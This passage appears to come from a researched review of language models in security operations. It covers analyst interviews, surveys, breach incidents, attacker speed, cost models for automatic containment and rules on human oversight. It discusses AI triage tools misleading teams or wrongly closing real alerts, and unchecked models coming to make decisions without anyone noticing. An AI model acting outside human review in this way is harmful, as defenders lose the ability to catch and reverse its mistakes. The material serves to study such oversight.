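| Triage | One analyst found the model too generic for customers' systems | Records of past alerts would make it useful |
| Checking the model's output | One engineer's senior colleagues check it by hand; a few participants don't always check | An analyst should review every assessment |
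| Giving the model relevant documents before it answers | One participant does this | Nearly all named it as a safeguard |

The preference for assistance in triage therefore mostly concerns systems that participants had not used. One exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, which already uses a language model to triage alerts about logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. The study does not report an error rate for that system.

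In the experience column of their summary tables, Thurner and colleagues mark any finding that at least one participant had experience of. The conference's reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better supported than it is.

### From false positives to missed attacks

In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above invented facts, biased output, data leaks and model drift. They feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and let an attack through. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience and how persuasively models explain even their mistakes. One manager predicted that people would keep skipping reviews because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions without anyone noticing. The security chief of the large company said it had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

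The interviews are good evidence that participants worry about over-reliance, but weaker evidence that this worry has replaced an older one. The researchers asked participants to rate five risks, which included over-reliance but not false positives. They also didn't interview the same people before and after they started using language models. However, participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw the list, so the list can't account for all of the result.

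A majority wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This could bring back the overload that analysts complained about in 2022. In the earlier triage example at Axelsson's small site, the model passed on 19 of the 20 real alerts a day and 50 of the 1,000 or so false ones. If a more cautious setting passed on 99% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones, analysts would get 0.8 more real alerts a day and about 150 more false ones.

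With the costs from the earlier review example, the cautious setting adds $4,500 in review costs and prevents about $32,000 in losses, assuming analysts still recognise 80% of attacks in a queue three times as long. If the longer queue lowers that share to about 77%, the gain disappears. The case for erring towards false positives therefore depends on whether analysts stay alert, which interviews can't measure.

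### Locking an account without asking

Participants disagreed about letting a model act by itself. One analyst considered automatic actions too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

Their jobs may explain part of the disagreement. The analyst who favoured locking works for an in-house SOC, while the one who opposed automatic actions works for an outside provider, where a mistake affects a paying customer. At another provider, a lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had no authority to shut down a customer's communications.

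The two analysts may also have had different accounts in mind. Suppose that wrongly locking an office worker's account overnight costs $200. With the other figures from the earlier containment example, locking it at once is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds about 2%, or 24% if analysts recognise 99% of attacks instead of 80%. For an account that runs a payment system, the cut-off could be as high as it was for the production server in that example, so both analysts could be right about the accounts they deal with. A SOC could settle much of the argument by listing which accounts it can safely lock.

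The security chiefs in the study considered automation essential because of the number of alerts. The analysts put more weight on manual checks, probably because they see the consequences of individual mistakes, while the chiefs are responsible for the whole queue.

### What people post about AI tools

Researchers can avoid influencing participants by studying what people write without being asked. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from between December 2022 and September 2025 about language models in security work.

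Triage and incident response were the most commonly discussed uses, appearing in 43% of the posts that mentioned a use. They appeared in only 18% of posts about uses people had adopted, behind writing scripts and queries (28%) and writing reports (26%). Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a model. In one, a self-described security chief said the company's system isolates computers and disables suspicious accounts by itself.

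Posters liked the speed of the tools much more than their reliability. Comments on efficiency were positive in 54 posts and negative in 10, while comments on reliability were positive in 3 and negative in 55. One senior analyst said average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two, but another poster said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

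In 18 posts, people credited language models with reducing false positives. Users can see this benefit in a shorter alert queue, but the queue also gets shorter when a model wrongly dismisses a real attack, so the posts are better evidence about workload than about security. Nath and colleagues could not verify who wrote the posts, and they note that Reddit users may be more enthusiastic about new technology than their colleagues.

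### The failures that teams notice

Crowley reports that 79% of SOC staff in the SANS survey use AI or machine learning, but only 36% use it as part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use it informally, so their managers may not know which verdicts depended on it.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a second SANS survey, which asked about failures and drew answers from 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. The security company Backslash sponsored the report. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst and so has little to gain from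 exaggerating such failures.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the tools got worse. Active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so more teams had a chance to see them fail.

These figures also include only the failures that people noticed. Just 25% of respondents track recall. The 32% who said that AI had never misled their team may have reliable tools, or they may be unable to detect wrongly closed alerts. Only 37% were confident in AI triage without human involvement, and 30% in its ability to confirm a real threat. This caution fits the interviews, but without measuring recall, few teams can tell whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough.

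Security staff's stated views only partly match their behaviour. In the 2022 survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 practitioners said that detection and the first analysis of an alert need a person. eSentire's query logs fit that view, since analysts rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict. Staff's confidence in their own checking is harder to accept. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey of 500 security staff by Swimlane, which sells security automation. Of those surveyed, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but nearly half of the analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong "not malicious" verdict. The two groups differ, and many AI errors are easier to spot than the ones Bono planted, but a SOC would be unwise to rely on its analysts' own estimates of how well they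 catch errors.

A preference for human review also assumes that the review would happen. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC, but trust is still lacking* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. Dropzone AI sells automated investigations, so it benefits from a high figure. Still, if the true figure is close to 55%, alerts that AI doesn't assess will often not be assessed by anyone.

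### Whether analysts will keep their skills

Some staff fear losing the skills needed to catch a model's mistakes. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that few people can still read a paper map, and predicted a generation of SOC staff who cannot work without language models. In Swimlane's survey, 24% of respondents said that AI had already limited their ability to build skills.

Job satisfaction is a poor guide to whether AI is weakening analysts' skills. Muncaster reports that 88% of respondents said AI had made their work more satisfying, and that satisfaction was almost the same whether people thought AI was helping or limiting their skills. Managers who ask only whether analysts like the tools could miss a decline in skills.

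The concern is greatest for beginners. In Swimlane's survey, 47% expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, mostly through higher requirements for junior jobs. In the Reddit discussions, 28 posts addressed which jobs AI might replace, and the posters widely agreed that Tier 1 work was the most exposed. One poster's company had dismissed all eight of its Tier 1 staff. Scripted automation had taken over nearly all of their work before an AI tool took over the phishing reports, so language models were only part of the cause.

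Nath and colleagues point out that supervising a model takes experience, which analysts have traditionally gained through the entry-level work that the model now does. Some of the participants Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought the tools help junior staff most. None of these studies tested analysts' skills before and after AI arrived, so they show that staff are worried but not that their skills are declining.

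A SOC could measure this by having junior analysts investigate some of the randomly audited alerts and staged attacks without AI, which would also give them practice.

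## Incidents, attack speed and the case for automatic response

The two analysts who disagreed about locking accounts were each worried about a real kind of failure. At Target and 3CX, people didn't act on alerts from security software. In the McAfee and CrowdStrike incidents, faulty updates to security software disabled customers' computers before anyone could step in. None of the four incidents involved a decision by a language model, but they still matter for automatic response because the damage depended on how many machines a mistake reached, how soon someone noticed and how hard it was to undo.

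Incidents like these can't show which kind of failure is more common, because attacks that automatic tools stop and false alarms that people rightly ignore seldom make the news.

### Warnings that people did not act on

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), written by the committee's majority staff, pieces together a timeline from press reports and outside analyses:

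- 12 November: the attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
- 30 November: they install malware for moving stolen data out, and a detection tool made by FireEye raises urgent alerts.
- 2 December: they install upgraded versions, which set off more alerts, and the data starts to leave.
- 12 December: the US Justice Department tells Target about the breach.

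The FireEye tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. The team also did not react to the tool's alerts, which carried the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff suggest that analysts may have taken the alerts for false positives if the tool raised alarms often.

Automatically deleting the malware might have stopped the theft, but probably not the intrusion. The attackers had already been inside Target's network for more than two weeks, and they replaced their malware twice within days of installing it. Disconnecting the server would have been a stronger response. Target also had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first loss of data, ample time for a person to investigate. The case therefore supports answering urgent alerts more strongly than it supports acting within seconds.

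The 3CX case reflects worse on human judgement, because people did look into the warning. Attackers had planted malicious code in 3CX's desktop phone app. The company had more than 600,000 customers, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. From 22 March 2023, SentinelOne's security software detected suspicious behaviour in the app and blocked it. Some customers asked about this on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to treat it as SentinelOne's error. A week later, the security company CrowdStrike published evidence of the attack.

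3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied ignoring the alerts. He told The Register that the company had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and found nothing (reposted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). He said such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps that make calls over the internet), and that the company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

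The reasoning about base rates was sensible, but the scan was weaker evidence than it looked. If 2% of such alerts are real and the scanners recognise 95% of malicious files, a clean scan lowers the probability that the alert is real to 0.1%. But if they recognise only 10% of brand-new malware hidden in a genuine company's app, the probability falls to 1.8%. A second scan adds little, because scanners that missed the file once will mostly miss it again. With so many customers exposed, even a 1.8% chance justified a thorough investigation.

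Automatic action worked well here. SentinelOne (2023) says its software quarantined the infected installers immediately by default, so customers who kept that setting were protected while people still debated whether the alert was real. If the alert had been false, those customers would have lost a phone app for a few days and then reinstalled it.

### Automatic changes that did the damage

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. Computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection. eWeek reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients who did not have serious injuries.

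The companies that had automated most thoroughly were the worst placed to recover. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, Bruneau (2010) explained that McAfee's central management tool seemed to have spread the bad update faster within organisations. The tool could not deliver the repair because the affected computers were offline, so staff generally had to fix each one in person. One reader commented that their organisation sends updates to a small test group first, which had "served us well".

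A McAfee spokesperson first said that the update had passed quality testing. A day later, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010), the company blamed a recent change to its testing system, which had let the faulty file through. It estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its customers.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was much larger. Its software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new rules for spotting attackers' behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a faulty rule at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the rule crashed 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected ones ran critical services.

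CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that could refer to 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, and the software crashed Windows by reading past the end of its list. The program that checked new rules was also written as if there were 21 inputs, so it approved the rule.

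CrowdStrike had released the rule partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked, but none of them had tested the part that failed. A model's good record on familiar alerts is similarly misleading when a new kind of alert arrives.

The company describes these rules as separate from its AI. It sent them to everyone at once, although it already released new versions of the main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind.

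### What staging can and cannot catch

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before widening or reversing the release. If the July rule had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting would have done little harm in this case, since the rule's purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

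Withdrawing a decision is much easier than undoing its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule in 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online. Before calling an automatic action reversible, a team should try to reverse it on a machine that has lost its network connection.

Releasing changes in stages works best for catching obvious failures. A team will notice within minutes if a new rule crashes computers, but a new triage model that wrongly closes 5% of attack alerts shortens the queue and draws no complaints. It could pass every stage and look like an improvement. To catch that kind of error, the team has to run simulated attacks and audit closed alerts at each stage.

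The same difference probably helps explain why comparable public accounts of language models failing at triage or containment are hard to find. A wrongly closed alert becomes public only if the attack succeeds, investigators trace it to the closure and the organisation publishes what they found. The documented errors from 2025 and 2026 are mostly small, such as the university assistant's false report of malware. The SANS survey mentions misdirected teams but lacks the details an incident report would give. The shortage of publicly reported failures is therefore weak evidence that these systems are safe.

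### How fast intruders move

The main argument for acting without approval is that intruders may finish before anyone approves anything. Several security companies publish measurements, which cover different stages of an attack:

| Source | What it measures | Typical figure | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | entry to reaching a second machine, criminal intrusions | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds |
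| ReliaQuest, 2025 | entry to reaching a second machine | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks, October 2024 to September 2025 | entry to data theft | not given | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter |
| Mandiant, 2025 | entry to hand-over to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median) | not given |
| Mandiant, 2025 | entry to detection | 14 days (median) | not given |

The first two rows show breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest (2026) both found that it had fallen sharply since 2024, when ReliaQuest's average was 48 minutes. The two companies reached similar averages from their own cases, which is moderately good evidence, but both sell automated defences. Neither average includes intrusions that nobody detected.

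The 72-minute figure applies only to "the fastest cases" in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which is based on more than 750 major incidents. The company's press release, reprinted in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), specifies that these were the fastest 25% of intrusions, for which the figure had been 285 minutes a year earlier.

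One criminal group often breaks into a network and passes the access to another, which may then install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds (Kutscher, 2026). It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The 22 seconds cover only the hand-off, not the whole attack, but such a short gap makes minor malware alerts more dangerous to ignore. Kutscher advises treating them as high priority, which is a problem for any system that saves time by closing low-severity alerts.

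Some attackers steal data without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that tricks employees by telephone into giving up their logins and then copies data from online services. In one case, the group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

At the other extreme, half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated had lasted at least 14 days before anyone detected them, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Faster containment helps only after an alert has been raised and a person or program has classed it as serious. Palo Alto Networks often found afterwards that the evidence had been in the logs, but spread across unconnected tools. Software that gathers this evidence automatically could help, and it wouldn't need permission to disconnect anything.

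### How fast people respond

An analyst can investigate an alert within CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, but only just. In the university pilot, researchers took about 16 minutes to handle a ticket by hand. If the alert appears as soon as the intruder enters, that leaves 13 minutes for the alert to wait in the queue and for someone to contain the attack. If the alert appears ten minutes later, only three remain. An overnight alert could wait eight hours if the team has no night shift.

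ReliaQuest directly compares automated and manual response, but its figures are inconsistent. It has reported manual containment times of both "16 hours on average" and "up to 16 hours", compared with four minutes using AI and automation. It had earlier reported 6.3 hours for its customers' manual containment in 2024 and "as little as" three minutes with automation, which compares an average with a best case.

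If both manual figures are averages, manual response took two and a half times as long after a year, more likely because the measurements cover different cases than because people became slower. Teams tend to automate simple responses first, such as resetting a password, and leave the difficult ones to people. The advantage of automation for the same incident is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 16 hours and four minutes, but even a reduction from one hour to four minutes would be enough to outpace many intruders.

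The volume of possible attacks to check strengthens the case for automatic response. CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who look for attacks in customers' data, get more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. People can't read that many leads, so software has to discard most of them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what software recommends, also weakens the case for requiring human approval, since an analyst who approves every proposed isolation of a machine adds only delay.

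The most persuasive case for automatic response is a narrow one, in which software disconnects a suspect machine for a limited time and an analyst then decides whether to release it. The intruder cannot exploit the wait for an analyst, and the decision to release the machine still draws on the analyst's knowledge of the organisation.

### A laptop and a payment server at the same confidence

The earlier rule for containment ignored the damage that an attack does while an alert waits, and assumed that nobody reviewed the case after an automatic isolation. Adding both changes the calculation. Suppose an analyst will review the case either way, so the review costs the same whether the software isolates the machine first or waits. An analyst who fails to recognise an attack also lets the loss happen either way. Two costs then remain:

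- If the alert is false, isolating first costs F, the disruption until the machine is back.
- If the alert is real, waiting costs the share d of the loss L that occurs before the analyst acts. This matters only when the analyst would have recognised the attack, which has probability h.

Isolating first is cheaper when

p × h × d × L > (1 − p) × F, which gives p > F ÷ (F + h × d × L)

In this invented example, the software gives an office worker's laptop and a payment server each a 20% chance of being under attack, and analysts recognise 80% of attacks. The laptop's alert comes at night, when nobody is on duty. An engineer is on call for the payment server and can respond within minutes.

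| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a successful attack (L) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of each hour wrongly offline | $200 | $50,000 |
| Hours until it is back | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of a wrong isolation (F) | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of the loss that occurs during the wait (d) | 50% | 5% |
| Average saving from isolating first | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Average disruption from isolating first | $1,600 | $80,000 |
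| Cut-off | 9% | 56% |

The software should isolate the laptop at once but ask before isolating the server, mainly because the server has an engineer who can answer. The server's importance doesn't explain the difference, since a more valuable machine makes both a needless isolation and a missed attack more harmful. If the engineer doesn't answer and half of the loss would occur during the wait, the server's cut-off falls to 11%, and the software should isolate it too. A sensible policy for the server is therefore to ask first and isolate it if nobody replies within a few minutes, which is the "acts unless vetoed" mode.

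A tested standby server that can take over within six minutes would also lower the cut-off, to about 6% even with the engineer available, because a wrong isolation would then cost $5,000. A milder action might have much the same effect. For example, the software could block all the server's outgoing connections except those to the bank, so payments continue while stolen data can't easily leave.

All of this depends on calibration. If the software reports a 20% probability but the true probability is 2%, isolating the laptop first saves $400 and costs $1,960 on average. The formula also treats each mistake as separate, but McAfee's and CrowdStrike's mistakes each affected many computers at once. A faulty rule that isolates 1,000 laptops in a minute would cost more than $2,000 per laptop, because the help desk couldn't restore them all by morning.

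A limit on automatic actions would contain such a failure. The software might isolate up to 20 machines in ten minutes and then need a person's permission to continue. A real ransomware outbreak could also reach that limit, so someone would have to be available to lift it quickly. Intruders may also exploit automatic isolation by setting off alerts on a machine they want taken offline.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

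Microsoft Defender already includes a system of this kind, called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines signals from sources such as email, accounts and devices into one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then acts on those. It can disable an account, or contain a machine by having other protected machines block communication with it. Analysts can reverse these actions afterwards, and customers can exclude particular accounts and devices.

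Acting on one bad rule caused McAfee's failure. Requiring several signals to agree is a reasonable way to avoid this, but the signals have to be fairly independent. Two detectors that react to the same unusual backup provide little more evidence than one.

Microsoft describes its standard for acting as high confidence. A customer comparing that standard with the cut-offs above would want to know how often actions at that level are wrong, separately for laptops and servers. Customers can estimate these error rates from the actions their own analysts reverse, though the estimates are only as reliable as the analysts' checks.

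### What official texts require

Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. Isolating a controller might stop a pump or leave operators unable to monitor it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and partner agencies in several countries published in December 2025, advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to add safeguards so that AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. It treats people as responsible for safety, whatever the software recommends. The advice is consistent with the worked example, since wrongly isolating a controller in a water plant may cause irreversible harm.

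The Cyber AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is broader. Its preliminary draft, also from December 2025, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Both documents are guidance, and neither gives a probability above which software may act alone.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding but covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

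The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It comes close for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for other high-risk systems, which suggests that software could isolate a machine immediately, provided that a competent person can monitor the software, reverse the isolation and switch the software off.

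Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. That text guides interpretation but isn't binding, and a product with other functions could still count as high-risk. For example, a tool that also evaluates employees' behaviour at work might come under the Act's separate category for employment.

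These duties don't apply yet, even for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.
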